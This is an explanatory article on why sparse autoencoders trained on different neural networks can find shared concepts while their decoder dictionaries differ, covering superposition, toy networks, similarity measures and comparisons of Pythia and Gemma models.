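# Why sparse autoencoders can find similar concepts in different neural networks while fitting their activations differently

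## What a sparse autoencoder learns, and two ways to compare two of them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, called the host model. The SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary, and many of those directions respond to something a person can name. Examples in *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) include the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrases and Hebrew script in language models, and dogs' shadows in vision models.

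Comparing SAEs helps researchers judge whether they need to study every new model separately. If SAEs trained on two models learn much the same dictionary, a description worked out on one model may also apply to the other. Published comparisons disagree about how similar the dictionaries are, partly because researchers can compare either when the directions become active or the directions themselves.

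### Activations and superposition

Each layer of a neural network produces a vector of numbers called its activation. In a transformer, the design behind most large language models, each layer reads a running sum called the residual stream and adds its output to that sum. A language model keeps one such sum for every token (a word or a piece of a word). The sum is 512 numbers long in Pythia-70m, a small open research model, and 4,096 numbers long in Llama 3 8B.

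A single number in an activation rarely stands for anything in particular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) instead describes a concept as a direction in activation space. In this account, when several concepts are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these overlapping directions to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

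The simplest experiment in "Toy Models of Superposition" passed five artificial features of unequal importance through a layer with two dimensions. When the features were present on most inputs, the trained network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a regular pentagon.

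Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a cosine of about 0.31, so a straightforward readout of one feature also picks up 31% of its neighbour's value. This interference is tolerable because sparse features are rarely present together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the smallest case, in which a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, stores two features that are each present independently with probability $p$. A readout that treats positive $h$ as the first feature and negative $h$ as the second goes wrong only when both are present, which happens with probability $p^2$. It accounts for a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or about 95% at $p = 0.05$. The best linear readout accounts for only 50%, however rare the features are. Recovering concepts from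 superposition therefore takes a nonlinear step, which an SAE's encoder provides.

### The autoencoder and its loss

An SAE has two parts. In the standard form, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write it, the encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer vector $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

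Each entry of $z$ belongs to one latent, a unit of the SAE. The whole vector $z$ is the code for that input, and most of its entries are zero. Each latent also has its own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, called its decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction when active. There are usually many more latents than dimensions. One set of SAEs for Pythia-70m has 32,768 latents for 512 dimensions, and Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

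Training adjusts both parts to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total size of the code, which pushes most latents to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training uses no labels, so concepts appear in the dictionary because they help reconstruct the activations from few active latents.

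The common variants differ mainly in how the encoder picks the active latents:

- ReLU keeps every latent whose input is positive and relies on the penalty to make those few.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest and zeroes the rest, with no penalty needed.
- JumpReLU keeps a latent only if its input exceeds a threshold learned for that latent.

Two numbers describe the result. $L_0$ is the average number of latents active on an input; TopK sets it directly. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

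$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction. Always answering with the mean scores 0, and an SAE that does worse than the mean has a negative score, which can happen on activations unlike those it trained on. The two numbers belong together, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $L_0$ approaches the number of dimensions. Nor should one imagine the typical score as close to 1. Shi and colleagues cite the 2024 report by Templeton and colleagues on Claude 3 Sonnet, whose SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance at each of three dictionary sizes. That can leave as much as a third of the variation outside the dictionary.

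### The code and the dictionary

Leave out the bias terms, write $D$ for the decoder matrix, and the whole construction reduces to

$$x \approx Dz$$

The code $z$ records which concepts are present in an input and how strongly. The dictionary $D$ records how the host network represents those concepts as directions, with particular lengths, angles and overlaps. The code and dictionary can vary independently, so two networks can share $z$ and differ in $D$.

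Suppose two networks each store the same five concepts as a pentagon in two dimensions, and the concepts are equally important and equally rare. The first network places them around the circle in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the second in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. The training objective favours neither order. Concepts that are adjacent in the first network, with cosine 0.31, are two places apart in the second, with cosine −0.81, and vice versa. The correlation between the two networks' ten pairwise cosines is therefore exactly −1, even though their codes are identical on every input.

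Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, put this into general form. The usual way to compare two networks without any SAE is to run the same inputs through both, measure how similar each pair of inputs looks inside each network, and check whether the two sets of similarities agree. If $x = Dz$ holds exactly, the similarity of inputs $i$ and $j$ is

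$$\langle x_i, x_j\rangle = z_i^{\top} D^{\top} D\, z_j$$

The matrix $G = D^{\top}D$ holds the inner products between all the dictionary's directions. So the measurement mixes the concepts in the two inputs with the packing. When the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Liu and colleagues show that for large samples the agreement between networks $a$ and $b$ depends on the packing alone:

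$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a G_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(G_b^2)}}$$

For two unrelated random packings of $n$ features into $m$ dimensions, with $m$ much smaller than $n$, the agreement is roughly $m/n$. For a thousand shared features in 50 dimensions, that is about 0.05. In their simulations, a pair of networks with identical features could even have lower agreement than a pair that shared only some of them, because the first pair had compressed its features more.

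Low agreement of this kind need not mean that information is missing. Results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, guarantee that $z$ can be recovered if at most $k$ features are active at once, $m$ is at least on the order of $k\ln(n/k)$, and $D$ roughly preserves distances between sparse vectors. With ten active features out of a thousand, $k\ln(n/k)$ is about 46. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation depends on its assumptions. Real features co-occur, and two hosts trained on similar text may well pack them in related ways, in which case the raw agreement would fall less.

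Compressed sensing also takes $D$ as known, whereas an SAE has to estimate $D$ and $z$ together. The equation alone doesn't determine them, since for any invertible matrix $M$, $DM^{-1}$ and $Mz$ reproduce the same activations as $D$ and $z$. Sparsity removes most of these alternatives, because $Mz$ will nearly always have far more nonzero entries than $z$, but it does not necessarily remove all of them. Even in the best case, the order of the latents is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect latent 17 in one SAE to correspond to latent 17 in another. Any latent-by-latent comparison therefore has to begin with matching, which means pairing the latents of the two SAEs.

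### Two senses of "architecture", three sources of difference

In this literature, "architecture" can mean the design of the host, such as a transformer or Mamba (a language-model design that processes text without a transformer's attention mechanism), or the design of the SAE (ReLU, TopK or JumpReLU). Hindupur and colleagues use the second meaning when they warn that switching architectures can reveal some concepts and hide others, because each SAE encoder builds in an assumption about how concepts are laid out.

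Two dictionaries can therefore differ for three reasons. The host networks may differ in design, size, training data, or only in random seed. The SAEs may differ in design, including the number of latents and the setting of $L_0$. The SAE training runs may also differ, because a new random initialisation or data order can produce a different dictionary from the same design and activations.

Comparisons across hosts often change the SAE design and the training run as well. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024), for instance, compares Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 using publicly available SAEs. One has 65,536 latents and a gated encoder (which decides separately whether a latent is active and how strongly), and the other has 32,768 latents and a JumpReLU encoder. An experimenter can use the same design for both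 hosts, but the effect of the training run is harder to remove because two hosts always require two fits. The sensible baseline for any disagreement between hosts is therefore how much two SAEs disagree when they share a host. If refitting on the same activations already produces a 25% mismatch, most of a 30% mismatch between hosts could come from refitting alone.

### Four comparisons and what each leaves out

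Correlating activations compares the codes of two SAEs. Researchers run the same text through both hosts, record how active every latent is on every token, and correlate each latent of the first SAE with each latent of the second. Lan and colleagues then pair each latent with its most highly correlated counterpart. The method needs hosts that split text into the same tokens, and it can assign several latents to one partner. To remove poor pairs, Lan and colleagues discard those whose strongest activations fall on punctuation, spaces or padding, and keep only pairs that share at least one keyword among their top five tokens. In their main results, they also drop the many-to-one pairs. Removing the punctuation-type pairs raised their later similarity scores significantly. Correlation ignores decoder directions, so it does not measure packing. An average over the remaining pairs also excludes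 every unmatched latent, so these are missed unless they are counted separately.

The cosine between decoder directions tests the dictionary. For two SAEs on the same layer of the same host, it is easy to interpret, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 a right angle. The average cosine depends on the matching rule, because letting every latent take its nearest neighbour gives an average at least as high as one-to-one pairing. The cosine does not measure whether a latent activates when it should. Shi and colleagues describe a toy experiment by Bal (2026) on 22 features, each of which had a decoder direction with a cosine above 0.90 to the true one. The latent stayed inactive whenever its feature was present for 2 of the 22 features in a well-trained SAE, and for as many as 17 in a degraded one.

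Raw cosine is generally meaningless between different hosts. Pythia-70m has 512 dimensions and Pythia-160m has 768, so the inner product of their vectors is undefined. Equal widths don't help much. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can multiply a model's word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words at its input) by any invertible matrix $M$, and the weights that read them by $M^{-1}$, without changing the model's outputs. This changes every direction $v$ to $Mv$. The cosine between the old and new directions reflects the arbitrary choice of $M$ and carries no information about the concept. They list the transformer residual stream as another place where no set of axes is special. For two unrelated sets of axes in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between directions for the same concept would typically be about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, in size. Even a perfect match should therefore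 be expected to have a low cosine across hosts. The objection is weaker for a model and a fine-tuned copy of it, since the copy starts out with the original's axes.

Relational similarity avoids this problem by comparing directions only within the same host. For a set of matched latents, it computes the distances or angles between decoder directions in each SAE, then measures how well the two sets of values agree. Rotating a dictionary by $R$ doesn't change these values, because $(RD)^{\top}(RD) = D^{\top}D$. Lan and colleagues use one such measure, representational similarity analysis (RSA), alongside SVCCA, which looks for aligned subspaces. They compare each score with the scores of randomly shuffled pairings. A higher score than the shuffled pairings shows that the arrangement is shared to some extent, but not that it is the same, and a modest correlation over many latents can pass this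 test comfortably. The score also depends on every decision made during matching. Finally, although rotation preserves distances and angles, a matrix $M$ that stretches some directions more than others can change them while leaving the host's outputs untouched, as in the embedding example.

Researchers apply relational measures to both latents and inputs, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Distances between decoder directions depend only on $D$, while distances between the activations for different inputs depend on both $z$ and $D$, as the formula from Liu and colleagues shows.

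Reconstruction quality measures only how well the product $Dz$ matches the activations. One can compare the explained variance of two SAEs, each on its own host, or feed one SAE activations from a source it never trained on. Neither comparison identifies the concepts. Gao and colleagues note that, in the extreme, an SAE of unlimited width with a single active latent per input could reconstruct perfectly by scattering directions densely through the space, while finding no structure. Shi and colleagues review a less extreme case from synthetic experiments by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, built activations from them, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents. Two of the designs, JumpReLU and a batch version of TopK, explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a decoder direction with a cosine above 0.8. Plain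 TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions under a constant firing rate, so the failure depends on the SAE's design.

It is also risky to infer from a difference in explained variance that two models have different concepts. Gao and colleagues found that, with 32 latents active per input, SAEs trained on larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error. Two SAEs of equal size can therefore differ in explained variance because one was trained on a larger model, whether or not the models' concepts differ.

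### The apparent contradiction

In their summary of earlier work, Lan and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs learn both shared and different features. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found latents in different models that activate on the same concepts, and other researchers found latents for the months of the year arranged in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. But Leask and colleagues (2025) and Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that a notable share of the latents in one SAE are unique to it. Paulo and Belrose report that even SAEs trained on the same data learn different features.

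The split between $z$ and $D$ suggests how sparse autoencoders could find similar concepts in different hosts while fitting their activations differently. If hosts share concepts but arrange their directions differently, latents should correlate well across hosts on the same text, while raw cosines between decoder directions would be uninformative. Relational similarity could range from low to high, depending on how tightly training constrains the arrangement. Explained variance could differ widely even if the concepts were the same.

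That explanation covers disagreement between hosts, where $D$ can change. It does much less to explain why two SAEs trained on the same activations of the same host disagree, because the packing is fixed and the axes are shared. If latents don't match in that setting, the SAE is choosing among several workable dictionaries, and some of the mismatch between hosts may have the same cause.

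## Small networks with known features, which arrange the same features differently

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so when two SAEs fail to match, the mismatch could come from the networks they were trained on or from the SAEs themselves. Toy networks make it easier to tell which, because the experimenter chooses the features and can read their directions off the weights.

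### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose three networks each store the same three features in two neurons, along directions of length 1:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Network B | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Network C | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |

Network A puts features 1 and 2 at opposite ends of one axis and feature 3 at a right angle to both. Network B puts features 1 and 3 at opposite ends of one axis and feature 2 at a right angle to both. Network C is Network A rotated by 90 degrees.

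An ideal SAE for each network has the true feature directions as its decoder directions. Its encoder takes the inner product of the activation with each direction and applies a ReLU. If only feature 1 is active in network A, with strength 0.7, the activation is (0.7, 0). The inner products are 0.7, −0.7 and 0, so the code is (0.7, 0, 0), which is correct. The encoder recovers any single active feature in all three networks, because every other direction is either opposite to that feature's direction or at a right angle to it. An opposite direction gives a negative inner product, which the ReLU sets to zero, and a direction at a right angle gives an inner product of zero.

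The codes therefore agree perfectly on these inputs, but two measures of similarity between the dictionaries rank the networks differently. Matched directions in A and C have a cosine of 0 for every feature, although the angles between features are identical in the two networks. Between A and B the average cosine is 1/3, because feature 1 happens to point the same way in both. Raw cosine ranks B as closer to A than C is, even though only C shares A's arrangement. Relational similarity correctly ranks C as closer. The cosines for the pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 are (−1, 0, 0) in both A and C and (0, −1, 0) in B, so the correlation is 1 between A and C and −0.5 between A and B.

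The codes stop agreeing when features 1 and 2 are active together. At equal strength they cancel in network A, giving an activation of (0, 0). The SAE's code and reconstruction are also all zeros, so it reconstructs the activation perfectly but misses both features. In B the same input gives (1, 1), the inner products are 1, 1 and −1, and the encoder identifies both features correctly. A's problem remains when the strengths are unequal. With feature 1 at 1 and feature 2 at 0.4, its activation is (0.6, 0), the same as for feature 1 alone at 0.6, so no encoder could tell the two cases apart. B has the same problem with features 1 and 3.

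A blind spot raises a network's loss more when the two features occur together more often. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) calculates this increase for a toy network that has already given each of its dimensions to one feature and then stores another feature opposite one of them. If each feature is active with probability $p$, with a strength drawn evenly between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas show that no longer ignoring the extra feature lowers the loss by $\tfrac{4}{3}p - p^2$. The blind spot raises the loss by $\tfrac{4}{3}p_{\text{both}}$, where $p_{\text{both}}$ is the probability that the two features are active together. For independent features with $p = 0.05$, the reduction is about 0.064 and the increase about 0.003.

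By this calculation, B has a lower loss than A if features 1 and 2 occur together more often than 1 and 3. If all the pairs are equally rare, the losses are equal, and the random initialisation can determine which arrangement a network learns.

### The same features from different seeds

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, tested whether trained networks arrange the same features differently. They trained toy networks to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons and then reconstruct them. At each size, they trained two networks that differed only in their random seed. They generated about 10 million inputs, with each feature present 10% of the time, and weighted errors on the most important feature about nine times as heavily as errors on the least important.

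A feature counted as shared if the product of the lengths of its directions in the two networks was at least 1. More features were shared as the networks grew, and at 32 neurons both networks represented nearly all 64 features.

Longon and colleagues compared how the networks arranged the shared features by treating each neuron as a list of its weights on those features. They used a measure called semi-matching, which pairs each neuron with the most correlated neuron in the other network, as Lan and colleagues do with latents, and averages the correlations. Several neurons can share a partner, so swapping the two networks can change the score. Almost every neuron's best correlation was below 0.5. When Longon and colleagues use semi-matching to compare activity instead of weights, they choose the partners on one part of the data and calculate the correlations on another.

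A low semi-matching score means that the neurons mix the features differently, but the angles between the features may still be the same. Rotating network A from the worked example by 45 degrees leaves every angle unchanged, yet the semi-matching score between the rotated and original versions is only about 0.68. A pure rotation is less likely in the networks that Longon and colleagues trained, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would change which values it sets to zero. Even so, their score can't be used to tell whether the angles differ.

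They then trained a separate TopK SAE with 64 latents on each network and compared the codes. When both sides have the same number of units, their main score, soft-matching, is the average correlation between paired units under the best one-to-one pairing. Comparing latents instead of neurons raised the score sharply for the 16- and 32-neuron networks. At 32 neurons it came close to 1, and they attribute the remaining gap partly to the SAEs' reconstruction errors. At 8 neurons the score fell. They suspect that the two small networks had too few features in common, which is plausible because an SAE cannot recover a feature that its network does not represent.

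Their theory explains why comparing neurons gives a low score even when two networks have the same features. If the features are uncorrelated, a neuron that carries one feature has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{n}$ with a neuron that mixes $n$ features equally, including that one. For $n = 3$ that is 0.58. If one network groups its features as (1, 2), (3, 4) and the other as (2, 3), (4, 5), the best-matched neurons share one of their two features and correlate at 0.5. Comparing the recovered features instead would give a score of 1 where compressed sensing guarantees exact recovery.

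The results were less uniform in full-sized image classifiers. Longon and colleagues trained two copies each of ResNet50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, from different seeds. Soft-matching scores were higher for latents than for neurons at both ViT layers tested and at the deeper ResNet50 layer, but lower at the intermediate ResNet50 layer.

The results also depended on the choice of score. With linear regression, the SAE latents of one network generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. Predicting latents from latents worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons, except in the 32-neuron toy networks. The paper suggests that the errors of the two SAEs add up. The researchers could not inspect how the image classifiers arranged their features, and they acknowledge that the SAEs may therefore have constructed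 new representations instead of recovering the classifiers' own.

### Why overlap lowers measured alignment

Semi-matching and soft-matching depend on individual neurons. Measures that ignore rotation avoid this problem, but they still depend on how each network arranges its features. The formula from Liu and colleagues shows this dependence, because it compares the tables $G$ of inner products between each network's feature directions.

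Networks A and C have the same table, so their agreement is 1. For A and B, the tables are

$$G_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The numerator multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results. The three diagonal entries contribute 3 and the rest contribute nothing, because the two networks overlap different pairs. Each denominator term sums the squares of one table's entries, which gives 5, so the agreement is 3/5, or 0.6. With three dimensions and no overlap, both tables would be the identity matrix and the agreement would be 1. Every overlap adds to the denominator, but it adds to the numerator only if the other network overlaps the same pair in the same direction.

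Liu and colleagues derived this result for representational similarity analysis applied to inputs and for linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which also compares tables of similarities between inputs. Linear regression gave much the same result in their simulations.

Without the assumption of uncorrelated features with equal variance, the same steps lead, for a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, to

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma G_a \Sigma G_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}\big((\Sigma G_a)^2\big)\,\mathrm{Tr}\big((\Sigma G_b)^2\big)}}$$

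For networks A and B, a correlation of 0.5 between features 1 and 2 lowers the agreement from 0.6 to about 0.45, and a correlation of −0.5 raises it to about 0.74. The networks are the same in each case, so a raw alignment score depends on the data as well as on how the networks arrange their features, and the same pair could score differently on different texts. Liu and colleagues expect their qualitative conclusions to hold for correlated features but leave the size of the effect to future work.

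One experiment tested whether shared features could be recovered from pairs of networks that learned to compress 1,024 synthetic features, with 32 or 64 active at a time, and then decode them. The two networks in each pair arranged the features differently, and their raw alignment fell as compression increased. Alignment calculated from the decoded features stayed near 1 until compression passed roughly the point where compressed sensing no longer guarantees recovery. SAEs trained only on the compressed activations recovered most of the lost alignment where recovery is possible.

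Liu and colleagues also tested two pretrained vision encoders, DINO and CLIP, on 50,000 ImageNet images. For most pairs of layers, a linear regression predicted one layer's activations better from the other layer's SAE latents than from its raw activations. This fits the theory, but the comparison favoured the latents in two ways. There were twice as many latents as activation dimensions, and Liu and colleagues trained the two SAEs jointly, with a loss that measured how well each SAE's latents reconstructed the other layer's activations as well as their own layer's. Because this training resembled the test, the improvement may not come entirely from undoing superposition.

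### How correlated features change the arrangement

If the cost of an overlap were the only influence on training, networks would just avoid placing features opposite each other when they often occur together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that networks can also benefit from making such features overlap. They trained autoencoders to record which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia text. If $f_j$ is 1 when word $j$ is present and 0 otherwise, the network's estimate for word $i$ is

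$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \ne i}\langle w_i, w_j\rangle f_j + b_i\Big)$$

The sum is the interference from other words. When words are rare and unrelated, this interference is noise, and the ReLU and a negative bias $b_i$ filter it out. But "December" and "Christmas" often appear together. If their directions have a positive inner product, "December" raises the estimate for "Christmas" when both are present. When "December" appears without "Christmas", the bias and ReLU can still keep the estimate at zero. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

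The reconstruction of some words depended almost completely on the words around them. The autoencoder could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when that was the only word in the input, but across real passages it explained more than half of the variance in the word's presence. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles".

How much a network relies on constructive interference depends on how many dimensions it has. In a smaller experiment with 12 artificial features, correlated in a cycle like the months of the year, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than 6 dimensions. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it mostly arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and by 12 dimensions they were at right angles. Two networks of different widths could therefore learn the same concepts from the same data but represent them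 with different angles between the concepts.

Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also affects how the network arranges features. Filtering out interference requires each direction to have a length of about 1, so the total squared length is about the number of features. An arrangement that relies on shared variation can work with a total of about the number of dimensions, which is much smaller, so the penalty favours it. In the autoencoders trained on Wikipedia text, words clustered by meaning at 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions, but they reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

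Frequency affected how features were arranged within a single network. As the autoencoders grew wider, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular to one another, while those for the rarer Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern. Two networks could therefore share the same geometry for one group of concepts but differ for another.

These findings give a reason to expect hosts trained on similar text to arrange related words similarly, at least if their widths and weight decay are also similar. But high relational similarity does not necessarily mean that either host represents the concepts well. Prieto and colleagues found that words still clustered by meaning even when the autoencoder explained less than 30% of the variance in their presence.

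Their autoencoder is much simpler than a language model, but a small transformer trained to track which words had appeared so far also showed clusters and a circle of months. Circles can also have causes other than correlations. A network that does modular addition can arrange numbers in a circle because its computation uses their sines and cosines, and this kind of circle is closer to a feature manifold.

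### Katta's argument from scaling laws

The toy experiments suggest that networks can share features but arrange them differently. Katta (2024) argues in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* that there is a limit to this. He thinks superposition within each layer cannot be a complete account of how networks represent features if networks with equal performance on the same data learn identical features.

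Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that a transformer's loss depends mainly on its number of parameters and only weakly on its shape. Katta starts from this finding and compares a deep network with one that has twice as many neurons per layer and a quarter as many layers. The number of parameters per layer grows with the square of the width, so both networks have the same total. He assumes that they reach the same loss and have therefore learned the same $F$ features, divided evenly among the layers.

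| | Deep network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | $d$ | $2d$ |
| Layers | $L$ | $L/4$ |
| Parameters, up to a constant | $d^2L$ | $d^2L$ |
| Total neurons | $dL$ | $dL/2$ |
| Features per layer | $F/L$ | $4F/L$ |
| Features per neuron | $F/(dL)$ | $2F/(dL)$ |

By this count, the wide network has twice as many features per neuron. Katta then uses the minimum width from compressed sensing, $k\ln(n/k)$, which becomes $n\,p\ln(1/p)$ when each of the $n$ features is active with probability $p$. He assumes that each network's width equals this minimum, so $p$ alone determines the number of features per neuron. Twice as many features per neuron then requires rarer features. But the training data determines how often a feature occurs, and both networks have the same training data, so they can't have the same features.

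The equality is the weakest step, because a network can be wider than the minimum. At $p = 0.01$, ignoring an unknown constant, the limit is about 22 features per neuron, so one network could hold 5 per neuron and the other 10 without either reaching it. The contradiction arises only if the deep network is more than halfway to the limit.

Guo and colleagues studied such a limit in a toy network with 10,000 equally important features, 50 of them active on a typical input. Below a critical width, training dropped some features entirely. Above it, the network represented them all, and its loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to its width. So the same features, equally sparse, could be packed at different densities. A weaker version of Katta's argument still holds, because in this model the loss per feature is proportional to the number of features per neuron. If his count is right, the wide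 network should have twice as much interference, and something else would have to compensate.

But narrow networks may not share all their features. Below the critical width, Guo and colleagues' network dropped features that were no rarer or less important than the ones it kept, so networks trained from different seeds could easily drop different features. That would also fit the low overlap that Longon and colleagues found at 8 neurons.

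Some evidence suggests that language models are on the wide side of the limit. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that the loss of open models falls roughly in inverse proportion to width, as its toy model predicts when all features are represented and overlap. Shi and colleagues report a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with the predicted 1. They caution that the supporting measurements treat tokens as features and cover only the part of the model that produces its output, so these measurements don't identify the cause of the loss throughout the network.

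Katta's count of features per layer is also doubtful, because it assigns each feature to only one layer. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites a finding by Balagansky and colleagues (2024) that most features in the residual stream stay relatively unchanged across layers. If every feature were present in every layer, both networks would have $F$ features per layer, and the wide one would pack them half as densely as the deep one, the opposite of Katta's result. The two densities would be equal if a feature lasted half as many layers in the wide network as in the deep one.

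It is less clear how many layers features persist through. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) describes a single SAE trained on every layer of a model, and its latents tended to be active at several layers. But that result combines many tokens, so a latent could be active at layer 3 on one token and at layer 8 on another without persisting through the layers in between.

Equal loss is also weak evidence of identical features. Kaplan and colleagues found that a 6-layer model came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer one, which still leaves room for differences. Width and depth may also reduce different kinds of error. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that loss falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because many similar layers average out their errors. If one part of the loss is inversely proportional to width and another to depth,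 Katta's wide network would have half as much width-related loss and four times as much depth-related loss. The total losses could match even if the networks had learned different features.

Katta suggests two directions, without claiming to have a solution. One is a form of compression in which the number of features per layer grows with the square of the width. A network twice as wide with a quarter as many layers could then hold the same total number of features, but he notes that this would require a scheme quite different from superposition. The other is that features are spread across several layers. Researchers have since developed crosscoders, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as learning one set of latents for many layers at once, so that a feature that persists doesn't have to be counted again at each layer. Fitting crosscoders to a deep and a wide network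 with equal parameter counts would test both of Katta's doubtful assumptions, by showing how many layers each feature spans and whether the two networks have the same features.

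## Transformer language models of different sizes and families

The toy experiments don't show how similarly real language models arrange the concepts they share. Lan and colleagues studied this in pairs of transformers. They expect two SAEs to have many different latents, but hypothesise that large parts of the spaces those latents span are still similar up to rotation. They consider this close to what Chughtai and colleagues (2023) call weak universality, in which models learn the same general principles but may implement them differently. Under strong universality, similarly trained models would develop the same features.

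### From shared text to matched latents

The main comparisons pair Pythia-70m (6 layers) with Pythia-160m (12 layers), and Gemma 1 2B (18 layers, 2,048 dimensions) with Gemma 2 2B (26 layers, 2,304 dimensions). They use SAEs that other groups had already trained, with 32,768 latents for each Pythia layer and 16,384 for each Gemma layer.

For each pair of layers, Lan and colleagues ran the same web text through both models (30,000 tokens for Pythia, 22,500 for Gemma). They paired the latents by correlation, applied the filters described earlier for punctuation, shared keywords and many-to-one pairs, and dropped pairs with a correlation below 0.1. They put the decoder directions of the remaining latents in two tables, with partners in the same row, and compared the tables using SVCCA and RSA. The p-value is the share of shuffled pairings that score at least as high as the real one.

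The text sample is small for so many latents. The SAEs for Pythia-70m have 16 latents active per token, so each latent activates about 15 times on average over 30,000 tokens. Rarer latents may activate only once or twice, and two such latents can correlate strongly by chance. However, tripling the text gave similar scores for the Pythia pair, except for an outlier at layer 3.

### What SVCCA and RSA measure

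SVCCA stands for singular value canonical correlation analysis. Call the two tables $X$ and $Y$, with one row for each of the $n$ matched pairs. SVCCA first reduces each table to the few directions, or components, along which its rows vary most. It then looks for the weighted sum of components on each side that correlates best across the rows:

$$\max_{a,\,b}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xa,\ Yb)$$

It repeats this for further sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations.

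RSA, the relational measure introduced earlier, here ranks the distances between pairs of rows within $X$, does the same within $Y$, and correlates the two rankings. The squared distance between two directions of length 1 is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so ranking the distances is the same as ranking the angles.

Rotating a dictionary changes neither the SVCCA score nor the RSA score. SVCCA is also unaffected by stretching or shearing of the components it keeps, so it can give a high score to two spaces that differ by much more than a rotation. RSA depends only on the order of the pairwise distances, not their sizes.

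SVCCA and RSA can give very different scores, as the toy networks A and B from the previous section show. Each network stores three features in two dimensions, but they place different pairs of features opposite each other. The three directions form a triangle in each network, and stretching, shearing and shifting can turn any triangle into any other. SVCCA with both components therefore gives a perfect 1, while RSA gives −0.5. Every shuffled pairing would also give an SVCCA score of 1, so the score means little without the shuffled baseline.

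### Scores by layer

Layer 0 never scored significantly above the shuffled pairings in either pair of models. Lan and colleagues suggest it may contain few meaningful features. For almost all the other layer pairs, the p-values were between 0 and 0.01 on both measures.

The middle layers of the two models were the most similar. In the Pythia comparison, layers 1 to 3 of the smaller model had the highest similarity to layers 4 to 7 of the larger one, and the smaller model's last layer was most similar to the larger one's later layers. The Gemma pair had much the same pattern. Layer 17 of Gemma 1 was most similar to the later layers of Gemma 2, and layer 2 of Gemma 2 had very low similarity to every layer of Gemma 1.

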